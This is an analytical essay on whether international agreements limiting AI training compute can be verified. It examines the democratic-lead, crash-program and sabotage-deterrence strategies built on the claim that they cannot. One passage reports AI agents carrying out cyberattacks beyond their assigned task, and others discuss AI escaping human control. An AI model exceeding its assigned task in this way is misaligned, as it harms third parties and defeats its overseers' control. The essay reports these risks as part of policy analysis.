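# The claim that AI agreements cannot be verified, and the race, crash-program and sabotage strategies built on it

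## What it means to say an AI agreement cannot be verified

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Several strategies for advanced AI start from the claim that the United States and China could not verify an agreement to limit it. Their proponents conclude that the United States should stay ahead of China or build the most powerful systems first, or that states should hold one another back by threatening sabotage. These arguments depend heavily on the word "unverifiable", which can mean at least four things. One hypothetical agreement is enough to show how they differ.

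Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any AI model with more than 10^25 arithmetical operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). Such a model is a very large collection of numbers, and a training run adjusts those numbers over weeks or months until the model does its tasks well. This takes thousands of specialized chips, housed in data centers with heavy power supplies and cooling. The computing power the chips supply is called compute, and it appeals to treaty drafters because they can count it in FLOP. Nobody has a comparable count of how dangerous a model is. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explicitly use the size of a training run as a proxy for risk.

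Real proposals look much like this invented deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above a strict threshold, leave small runs alone, and put those in between under inspection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Four of them give a figure for the strict limit, which is 10^24 operations in Scher's draft, 10^25 in another, and 10^27 in the other two, a thousandfold range. Developers have already trained models above 10^25, so the imagined deal would roll back existing practice, as arms reduction treaties have done with weapons.

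An Nvidia H100, the chip this literature uses as its unit, sustains perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a real training run. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in about a month, 1,000 would need nine or ten months, and 100,000 would need about three days.

Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, may lie well beyond the limit, and it is what makes the deal worth signing and also worth breaking. Many strategists expect it to bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for this. The gain in military capability would have to come as a sudden leap, since other states could match a gradual one, and it would have to undo the threat of nuclear retaliation. No model just over 10^25 operations comes near giving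 a state that advantage, and the limit is meant to stop both countries some distance short of it.

### How verification works

Verification begins with each government declaring its data centers, its chips and the training runs it has made. Monitoring, by instruments or people, must then establish that the declaration is true and complete. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks: making sure that no monitored site breaks the rules, tracking newly made chips into monitored sites, and finding chips kept off the list.

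Someone then has to judge whether the evidence shows a violation, which can be hard even when the basic facts are clear. Paula DeSutter, the US assistant secretary of state for verification from 2002 to 2009, recalls an example in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2009). The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces barred the Soviet Union from possessing SS-23 missiles after 1988. In 1990 the United States learned that there were SS-23s in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, none of which had joined the treaty. The missiles were plainly there, but in September 1991 the United States found only that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the treaty. The AI deal would raise its own questions, such as whether a developer that makes two runs of 6 × 10^24 operations each and later combines the results has made one forbidden run or two lawful ones.

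The last step is responding to a violation, which is strictly outside verification. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a 2002 handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warns that verification cannot substitute for enforcement. But the two are linked. A panel of government experts wrote in the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007) that the aim is to detect violations early enough for other states to counter the threat and deny the violator any benefit.

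Governments can get evidence in several ways, which the debate over AI often fails to distinguish. In an inspection, the inspected party agrees to give access to sites, records or hardware. Relying on consent is a weakness, because inspectors need visas, transport and permission to open doors. DeSutter notes that at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex, inspectors could visit only three of the many buildings. Espionage requires no agreement and gathers information about a rival's AI projects without the rival's consent, for example by recruiting an engineer or breaking into a network.

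Satellites don't fit neatly into either category. A state operates them from outside the other's territory, and arms controllers class them among "national technical means" of verification. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the parties to several arms control treaties promised not to interfere with one another's national technical means or impede them by deliberate concealment, but kept the right to frustrate intelligence gathering on anything else. The same photograph of the same building can therefore be lawful verification or unwelcome spying, depending on what the two governments have signed. Allan Krass concluded in SIPRI's *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985) that any precise boundary between verification and espionage is artificial and political. For the AI deal, a satellite may find a data center, but learning what the chips inside are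 computing requires access to the inside, with or without permission.

### Four claims that "unverifiable" can stand for

DeSutter, a skeptic of weak agreements, writes that no treaty is 100-percent verifiable. If "unverifiable" meant only "less than certain", it would apply to every arms agreement and would not distinguish AI agreements from the others. Her test has three questions. Can the United States and its allies detect prohibited activity better than a violator can hide it? Does the treaty meet their needs, given the other side's record and the consequences of a violation? Are there remedies that would reverse the damage in time? An agreement that fails on the last question is unverifiable in her sense even if every violation is detected. The official usage therefore covers much more than detection, and for AI it helps to consider its parts separately.

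**Not yet verifiable** is the claim that the methods to check an agreement have not been built or tested. Suppose the two presidents sign the 10^25 deal tomorrow. Inspectors could enter the declared data centers and count chips almost immediately, but they would struggle to tell, without reading the other side's secrets, whether those chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research and development first. The claim can be true even if the methods are ready in five years and catch each violation early, and governments punish the violations.

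The remedy is to develop the missing verification technology and use substitutes until it is ready. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often substitute for this technology, so they consider many agreements feasible even at short notice if there is political will. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of nuclear precedents and their lessons for AI, similarly argues for developing a secure and affordable way to check hardware without exposing private information. It also argues for setting up an early, incomplete verification system with the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want them closed. It concludes that these preparations would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control managed successfully.

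**Undetectable** is a stronger claim, that no feasible method would find a well-hidden violation. For example, the inspectors could have every instrument that anyone could build, while one side keeps 10,000 chips off its list in a disguised building and breaks the deal within a month. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site of this size is still mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it, but that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. Their lower figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. The example also assumes that the deal has no other flaw. The secret model is only slightly better than the permitted ones, so it gives no decisive lead, and other states would punish the violation if they learned of it.

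Because this case assumes that more research on detection would not help, the parties have to change what they promise. The United Nations panel recommends defining obligations, where circumstances allow, so that they can be effectively verified. Krass gives an example of what happens when this is neglected. In the 1960s, a ban on testing missiles with several independently aimed warheads would have been simple to verify, but once the missiles existed, verifying limits on their deployment became extremely difficult. An AI agreement could apply the same lesson by tracking chips from the factory, where they are few and traceable, instead of searching for them later.

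The claim **detected too late** is that a violator could gain a decisive lead before others could respond. Its plainest form is breakout, a dash for the forbidden capability by leaving or violating an agreement. For example, one side might expel the inspectors on a Monday, openly begin forbidden training at a declared data center of 100,000 chips, and pass the limit by Thursday. The other side would know from Monday but might still be unable to respond in time. The violator would not have superintelligence three days after passing the limit, so the claim also assumes that getting from the limit to a decisive advantage takes less time than the other side needs to act. This makes it at least as much a claim about how fast AI would improve as about monitoring, and better monitoring would not answer it.

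The parties would need more time to respond. They could keep fewer chips at any one site, or keep them switched off until inspectors approve the work, and they could prepare their response in advance. They could also lower the limit, to put more distance between permitted models and dangerous ones. Unfortunately, this would make hidden sites harder to detect, because a high limit forces a cheater to build something large enough to see, while a low one can be broken at a site small enough to hide. With the limit at 10^24, the secret 10,000 chips would need about three days to reach it instead of a month, and a thousand chips, in a building with the cooling plant of an ordinary hotel, would need about a month.

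**Unenforceable** is the claim that a violation would go unpunished even if the evidence were clear and there were years left to respond. This is the oldest of the four worries. Ikle (1960), in the RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, examined the likelihood that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain more than he loses. Half a century later, DeSutter thought the problem was still unsolved, and pointed to North Korea and Iran. Ifft, in a working paper for the Deep Cuts arms control project, calls effective response probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes.

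Inspectors and engineers can do little about this problem. The remedy is a penalty that a potential violator believes it would face. Ikle considered several possible consequences of a violation: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and steps that go further. For the AI deal, restoration would mean that the injured side resumes training above the limit, which it can credibly threaten only if it has kept its chips and staff. Katzke and Futerman expect that the prospect of a renewed race, with its danger of war, would be enough to enforce the agreement once leaders understood it, but a state that thought it could win the race might be less frightened. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze the response to a detected violation, so their findings on hidden sites neither support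 nor weaken this claim.

### The argument built on the claim

In its common form the argument runs as follows.

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage.
2. The rival will pursue it.
3. No agreement to hold back can be trusted, because nobody could verify it.
4. Therefore the United States must race to stay ahead, or build superintelligence first, or states must threaten to sabotage any rival that tries.

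Katzke and Futerman, who reject the argument, quote two advocates of its first premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage", and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". On the second premise, Katzke and Futerman observe that a state has a reason to race only if it understands what superintelligence would bring. They add that such a state would also see the dangers of racing, and might prefer to hold back if it could trust its rival to do the same. If that is right, the rival pursues superintelligence because it too believes that no agreement would hold, so the second premise depends partly on the third.

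The meaning of the third premise depends on what "verify" means. If the premise means that agreements are not yet verifiable, the conclusion holds only until they are, and the premise is also a reason to fund verification research. If it means that violations are undetectable, it rules out only agreements that a cheater could break inside a building small enough to hide. If it means that violations would be detected too late, it depends on the first premise, because the more sudden the advantage, the less useful any warning is. If it means that agreements are unenforceable, it would hold even if each government could see into every data center of the other. Refuting one of these versions does not refute the others, and much of the dispute over AI agreements consists of people refuting one version and leaving the rest unanswered.

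Even if we grant all three premises, the argument only rules out one option. It gives no reason to prefer any one of the three quite different strategies in its conclusion. The democratic lead strategy would keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI while denying rivals chips and other inputs. A crash program would be a state-led project, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to be the first to build superintelligence or general AI, meaning a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a form of deterrence in which a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

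## Keeping a democratic lead over China

Dario Amodei has argued for the democratic lead strategy in essays since 2024, and his company, Anthropic, has published its own version. Both start from a fear of what an autocratic government could do with very powerful AI and give much less space to whether China would keep an agreement.

The AI they have in mind is what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work on its own for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at once. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei thought it might be one or two years away, though it could take much longer.

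### The case against an autocratic lead

Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei argues that AI would remove this limit. A system that read every message could list a government's opponents before they organized, and swarms of autonomous drones could put down any remaining resistance. The same tools would work abroad. He thinks that if one country's military controlled such AI and other countries had nothing comparable, those countries would be as helpless as mice at war with humans.

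Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons would protect a country from this, because powerful AI might locate and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He concedes that none of this may be feasible. A decisive advantage in Katzke and Futerman's sense is therefore only a possibility, but he considers it too dangerous to ignore. As for the sudden leap that Katzke and Futerman also required, Amodei expects each generation of AI to help build the next, which could let the leading country pull away from everyone else.

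He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), because China is second only to the United States in AI and already combines autocracy with high-tech surveillance. He worries next about democratic governments, and would forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

Amodei also worries about a stable balance in which no power can conquer another but each uses AI to repress its own population. A deal with China that held both countries at the same level might prevent conquest without stopping the repression.

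### From a coalition to terms for outsiders

The strategy begins with a coalition of democracies, which Amodei called an "entente" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The coalition would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, much as the American Atoms for Peace program of the 1950s shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would be increasingly isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition.

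Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes a coalition whose members would share chips freely among themselves, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with democracies and then admit less closely aligned countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

Something like the supply-chain part of this already exists. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* describes Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure the inputs to AI. Israel and Qatar joined it within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. Qatar is a monarchy, so the United States seems to be choosing members more for what they can contribute to the supply chain than for how they govern.

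Denying China chips is meant to open up the lead. In January Amodei called refusing to sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centers perhaps the most important single action available. He thinks China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will very likely arrive within those years. He doesn't expect withholding chips to work for longer than that, because China will eventually build its own.

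Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do so, they would have to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centers, and prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The company also expects the lead to reinforce itself, since more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and models, and better models speed up further research.

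These figures are better evidence of a lead in compute than of a lead in models. If China's main chipmaker produces so little and China's best models are still only months behind, either the workarounds are very effective or following takes far less compute than leading. Anthropic blames the workarounds. Its evidence includes a prosecution over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. But if following also takes much less compute, stopping the workarounds would widen the lead by less than Anthropic hopes. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion, because it competes with the Chinese companies that these policies would hold back.

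In the scenario that Anthropic favors, American companies release a major new model in 2028 and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to write the rules for AI, and their lead gives them leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the other scenario, the two countries are nearly even, companies feel pressure to skip safety measures, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic supports safety talks with China and thinks they would go best while the American lead is large.

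The terms could greatly affect China's domestic politics. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) gives a sympathetic reading in which the coalition first offers autocracies the benefits of AI in exchange for nonaggression, then uses AI to defeat their censorship until the Chinese people achieve democratic reforms themselves. Amodei had himself proposed AI services and information channels that autocracies could not block. The CCP would have good reason to see such an offer as a plan to remove it from power, even if other governments might find the same offer attractive.

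### Where verification enters

In the June essay, Amodei argues for the coalition without any claim about verification. He justifies its chip controls and mutual defense by the military importance of AI and the danger of autocracy. Both reasons would be just as strong if the United States could inspect every Chinese data center.

In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, the autocracies would continue. He could not see how to convince the autocracies to stop, given the value of the technology and "the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism".

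This is the claim that an agreement would be unenforceable, one of the four claims that "unverifiable" can stand for. "Enforcement" might loosely include inspection, but Amodei gives no reason to think that violations would be undetectable. If anything, he suggests the opposite when he calls chips and chip-making tools the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, because a scarce physical input is a good thing for inspectors to count. He doesn't argue that verification methods are unready either. His expectation that a leader could pull away might support the claim that violations would be detected too late, but he uses it to argue for leading and doesn't estimate how long a violator would need.

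He is generally skeptical about international cooperation on AI, but sees bioweapons as a possible exception. He cites the precedent of treaties against biological weapons and observes that even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. The main treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspection system. His hope comes from a shared interest, which suggests that his doubts about other agreements are mainly about what China would want.

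The claim that an agreement would be unenforceable is also in tension with the rest of the strategy. A successful coalition would control chips that China wants. It could offer them on condition that inspectors see how China uses them, and cut off supplies after a violation. The lead would therefore provide some of the enforcement that Amodei finds missing. The coalition would first have to relax its embargo, because it cannot threaten to cut off chips it is not supplying. This leverage would last only the few years before China makes enough chips of its own.

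Most of the case against autocracy doesn't depend on the claim that AI agreements cannot be verified. Even if every violation were certain to be found and punished, AI would still be useful for repression, and denying chips to a repressive government would still weaken it. The case for refusing to slow down depends more on the claim, because it assumes that autocracies would keep developing AI even if democracies slowed down.

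Even with perfect verification and enforcement, an agreement that sets a common limit would allow the country that is behind to catch up. Under the imagined deal at 10^25 operations, the United States would give up its lead in the size of training runs, though it would keep more chips for running the models the deal allows. Someone who thinks parity with an autocracy is itself dangerous could reject the deal for this reason. A lower limit weakens this objection, because less capable models give either government less power.

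### Slowing down without losing the lead

In January, Amodei already saw room for slight moderation. He thought chip controls would delay the autocracies by a few years, and democracies could use this buffer to build powerful AI more carefully. By September he wanted much more moderation, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

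Two developments had changed Amodei's mind, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and Anthropic had published internal data on this trend in *When AI Builds Itself*. OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents that did things their developers did not intend could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

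Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether it follows its stated safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Amodei acknowledged this last step would be considerably harder.

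Verification is part of this strategy. Amodei believes voluntary coordination will go better with "the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators", as quoted in The Indian Express. This is inspection, since the company consents to the access. If rival companies are more willing to slow down when each can see that the others are doing so, the same should hold for rival states. Unlike rival states, though, companies in one country also have a government that can compel them.

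Amodei's condition is that the slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. To prevent this, he again proposes restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment, and better protection against model theft and distillation. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but if China kept to its own pace, each year of delay would shorten the lead by a year. In May Anthropic estimated the lead at several months or more, and hoped for 12 to 24 months by 2028. A one-year delay starting now could therefore use up the whole lead, and a two-year delay would use up even the largest lead Anthropic hopes to have.

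Chinese companies would also slow down somewhat, to the extent that they depend on distilling American models, and tighter chip controls would slow them further. If that were not enough, a delay as long as Amodei wants would require China's agreement. His position needed nothing from China in January, but it may now depend on the hardest of his three steps and on some way for each side to check that the other is complying.

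Some who welcomed the essay had in mind slower releases rather than slower research. Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, Outlook India reports. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) similarly argues that companies should keep pushing the frontier but be slower to release what they build. This would protect the American lead, but it would do less about dangers that arise while a company is still training or testing a model, and it would give China no reason to slow down.

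Neither government has taken up the plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*), and the Chinese press called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and describes Anthropic's voluntary steps towards them.

### Tegmark's objection

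*The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) argues that the entente would be a disaster for the side that won. Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, wrote the essay in response to Amodei's original proposal. He expects that if the West scales up quickly to win, China will do the same and both will cut corners on safety. He also thinks that general AI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He calls the competition a "suicide race" rather than an ordinary arms race, because both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, even if a democracy finishes first.

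A reader replied that the crux is whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Another pointed out that the two probabilities are linked, because a government can use AI to rule forever only if people still control the AI:

P(permanent authoritarianism) = P(permanent authoritarianism | control is maintained) × P(control is maintained)

People who agree about how dangerous an autocratic lead would be can therefore still disagree about the entente if they disagree about the last term. Suppose that a good outcome requires people both to keep control of AI and to avoid permanent authoritarianism. Suppose also that a race makes control less likely, and that a poorly verified agreement makes authoritarianism more likely because an autocracy might cheat its way into the lead. The following invented figures illustrate the difference verification could make.

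| View of AI control | Policy | Control is maintained | Authoritarianism, if control is maintained | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | Race for the lead | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| Optimist | Agreement, weak verification | 90% | 40% | 54% |
| Optimist | Agreement, strong verification | 90% | 20% | 72% |
| Pessimist | Race for the lead | 30% | 20% | 24% |
| Pessimist | Agreement, weak verification | 60% | 40% | 36% |
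| Pessimist | Agreement, strong verification | 60% | 20% | 48% |

The pessimist prefers an agreement even if verification is weak, while the optimist would sign one if verification is strong and race if it is weak. Tegmark is a pessimist in this sense, which helps explain how he can reject the entente without first showing that anyone could verify an alternative.

Tegmark replied to the first reader that even someone who thinks authoritarianism is much more likely than extinction should not build general AI without a convincing plan to control it. He argued that the United States and China could keep developing AI that they can control, and that nuclear deterrence would keep either from trying to conquer the other. Amodei's doubts about nuclear deterrence are relevant to this argument, because even AI that its owner fully controls might find the other side's submarines.

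In his January essay, Amodei indirectly answers Tegmark. He accepts that AI might escape human control, but considers the argument that it inevitably will too vague and theoretical to count as proof. He thinks better training, tools for examining a model's internals, monitoring and legislation can make the risk manageable. He has since moved closer to Tegmark on speed. In 2024 he favoured a coalition that would scale AI quickly, and in 2026 he favoured a slowdown, though he still insists that democracies keep their lead over China.

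In place of the entente, Tegmark proposes that each country set safety standards for AI as it does for drugs and airplanes. Companies could sell any "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, once they had shown that it met the standards. General AI would have to wait until its developers could give quantitative guarantees of safety. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, then harmonize them and press other countries to follow.

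At the start this plan needs little verification, because each government restrains its own companies for its own protection. It works as long as both governments believe that general AI would be uncontrollable. If one of them came to believe it could control general AI, it would have an interest in building it, and the other would want evidence that it was not doing so. Readers also objected that a tool AI could help someone build uncontrollable general AI. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would presumably ban unrestricted assistants as well. Inspectors would then have to judge what a model can do and whether its developer can control it, which is much harder than counting the chips in a building.

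## A government crash program to build superintelligence first

Leopold Aschenbrenner shares Amodei's fear of an autocratic lead, but he doesn't think private companies can keep the democracies ahead. In a book-length series of essays, *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), he predicts that the American government will take over the effort between late 2026 and 2028 and have superintelligence by 2030. He also explains why he thinks a treaty would fail. Five months after the essays came out, a commission that advises Congress on China made a crash program its first recommendation, without considering a treaty.

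### Why Aschenbrenner expects a treaty to fail

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a small lead in superintelligence giving a large military advantage. He imagines billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human, fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. His precedent is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The two armies were about the same size, but the ground war lasted 100 hours and killed 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. A few months might be enough during what he calls an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly build better successors.

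He therefore calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". A government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to worry about its dangers will also see that a few months' delay could leave it behind for good. It will be tempted to break the treaty and will fear that its rival is about to do the same, so he says breakout is "too easy". He adds that climate treaties have gone badly, even though he thinks climate is a dramatically easier problem.

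In a footnote, Aschenbrenner compares this with nuclear arms control. The treaties of the late Cold War left each superpower with thousands of warheads, which made cheating fairly harmless. If each side keeps 5,000 warheads and one secretly builds 500 more, the other can still retaliate, so the cheater gains very little. If both sides had promised to keep none, the same 500 would let the cheater dictate terms. He thinks agreements are also unstable when technology is changing fast, citing the naval limits of the 1920s, and that an AI agreement would have both problems.

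This is mainly the claim that a violation would be detected too late, combined with a claim about incentives. Concealment plays some part, since the footnote describes a violator "secretly starting a crash program". But if a lead of a few months is decisive, a violator could also win by racing openly.

Aschenbrenner gives no reason to think inspectors would miss such a program. In fact, he expects the largest training cluster to cost a trillion dollars and use 100 gigawatts of power, and a cluster that size would be extremely hard to hide. But a violator might not need a new cluster if it could use its declared data centers for forbidden research. Inspectors would probably notice, and the outcome would then depend on how long the breakout took.

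He also limits his claim to a tight race and to "the early phase around superintelligence". An agreement signed much earlier, when both countries were years away from anything decisive, could be more stable, but governments may not be worried enough to sign it then. Someone who wants a treaty would have to show that there is a period when governments are already alarmed but a breakout would still be slow.

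As with Tegmark's plan, much also depends on whether governments expect to control what they build. Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control seriously, but he thinks a country with enough time could manage that danger. If he is right, the first country to build superintelligence could gain a real advantage, and governments would be tempted to try.

### Why he wants the state in charge

One of his reasons for a state project, which he calls "The Project", is that superintelligence would be a weapon. He doesn't want a chief executive to command it, because that person might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military, whereas he thinks the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test.

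Another argument for a government project is that it could better prevent theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks China could easily steal American companies' weights and research secrets, and that no private company could protect itself against a determined Chinese effort. The government could vet researchers, monitor them constantly, move them to secure buildings and guard the data centers. He thinks the security benefits alone are almost enough to justify the project.

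He also thinks a single project could slow down more easily than competing companies. The project might delay a training run for three months because the safety tests were ambiguous, while a company that did so could lose to a less careful rival. He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with a situation that changed every week.

Aschenbrenner suggests a joint venture between the government, AI developers and cloud providers, which wouldn't require nationalizing the companies. Their relationship with the government would be like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's with the Pentagon. A few hundred researchers would work at a secure location, and the Senate would confirm the leading officials. Democratic allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would contribute people and industrial capacity.

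He is not confident that the government would run this well. He recalls that in the early days of atomic research, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, after months of delay. But he thinks the government is bound to step in once it understands superintelligence, and would do better to start early.

These reasons have little to do with verification. If the United States has decided to build superintelligence, they are reasons for the government to be the one that builds it, whatever inspectors could see in China. The failure of a treaty matters to the earlier decision whether to build it at all. But the project's secrecy could make a later agreement harder to verify, because measures that keep out Chinese spies would also keep China from learning whether the United States was holding back, unless the Americans let inspectors in.

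### The deal that comes after the lead

Aschenbrenner does propose offering China a deal, but only once the United States has a secure lead and is clearly going to win. The United States would first protect its research from theft and concentrate its resources in the project. With its allies, it would try to build a lead of about two years, some of which it could spend on safety.

The Americans would promise not to interfere in China's affairs or use superintelligence offensively, and would share its peaceful benefits. In return, China would give up its own superintelligence project and accept safety rules and limits on applications with military uses. Aschenbrenner would make a similar offer to other countries. His models are Atoms for Peace, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

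He proposes this order because he thinks each side could win by cheating before the race is decided. Afterwards, the trailing side would be too far behind to win by cheating, and the leader would be strong enough to punish it. He therefore rejects an agreement between near-equals but proposes one that a much stronger party can enforce.

This later deal would still need verification, because the United States would have to know that China had stopped. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the IAEA suggests inspections, although he doesn't explain how they would work for AI. Inspectors would look for chips and forbidden research, much as they would under an earlier treaty. If they could do that after an American victory, they could presumably do much of it before, when the remaining problem would be whether anyone could respond in time.

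China would also have to trust promises that it could not enforce. According to Aschenbrenner, the United States might by then be able to destroy China's nuclear forces, and China would have only a US promise not to interfere.

The period before the offer could be the most dangerous. Aschenbrenner expects countries that are falling behind to be tempted to disable the leader's data centers before the lead becomes irreversible. He hopes the deal would prevent such an attack, but he would offer it only once an American victory was clear, and China might attack before then. The risk of sabotage is central to the case that proponents of MAIM make against crash programs.

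### The commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made 32 recommendations to Congress in its November 2024 annual report. The first, in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), is to fund a program like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability".

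The commission defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system at the level of an ordinary person could meet the first condition, but the second is close to superintelligence. The proposed race is therefore more ambitious than the term AGI might suggest.

The commission asks Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to provide the money. It also wants the secretary of defense to assign a "DX" rating to items that AI companies need. DX is the highest priority in the system the government uses to direct industrial production for defense. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before others, so the project could get scarce equipment ahead of commercial customers.

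Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* notes that the commission gave no specific funding plan. The commission also left the program's design to the executive branch. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as it had worked with industry on the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. This arrangement resembles Aschenbrenner's joint venture, but the recommendation includes neither his security measures nor his plan to spend part of the lead on safety, and it proposes no later deal with China.

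None of the 32 recommendations concerns an agreement to limit AI or a way to verify one. The closest is a request that intelligence agencies assess whether they could spot signs that China was preparing for war, such as growing stocks of oil and food.

The report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describes China's participation in the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain and the talks between American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. The commission also found China unwilling to make firm commitments on military AI, noting that it did not support an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. This is evidence about what China is willing to sign, but the commission's account of these talks doesn't cover whether anyone could check China's compliance with an agreement.

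So the commission does not argue here that AI agreements are unverifiable. Anyone who argues from unverifiability to the commission's recommendation has to get that premise from someone else, such as Aschenbrenner.

Kuiken comes closer to making a claim about detection. He told Axios that Americans should expect China's progress to surprise them and not count on intelligence agencies for a warning. But he was talking about what the United States can learn without China's consent. If intelligence is that unreliable, the United States has a reason to move quickly, as he argues, but also a reason to want inspectors in Chinese data centers.

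In February 2025 commissioners were still promoting the report to lawmakers and officials, while Congress was mostly occupied with budget legislation. The commission's emphasis has since changed. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is a single government body to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions. In March 2026, the commission's *Two Loops* (2026) repeated the definition of AGI but concentrated on China's open models, which anyone can download and run, and their use in manufacturing. These documents don't establish whether Congress has taken up the crash program or dropped it.

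### Was China racing?

In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day as the commission's report, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused the commission of calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". The commission's own chapter gives this criticism some support. It puts the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. It cites an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in high-volume production of leading-edge processors, and reports that Alibaba's chairman thought Chinese AI companies were at least two years behind.

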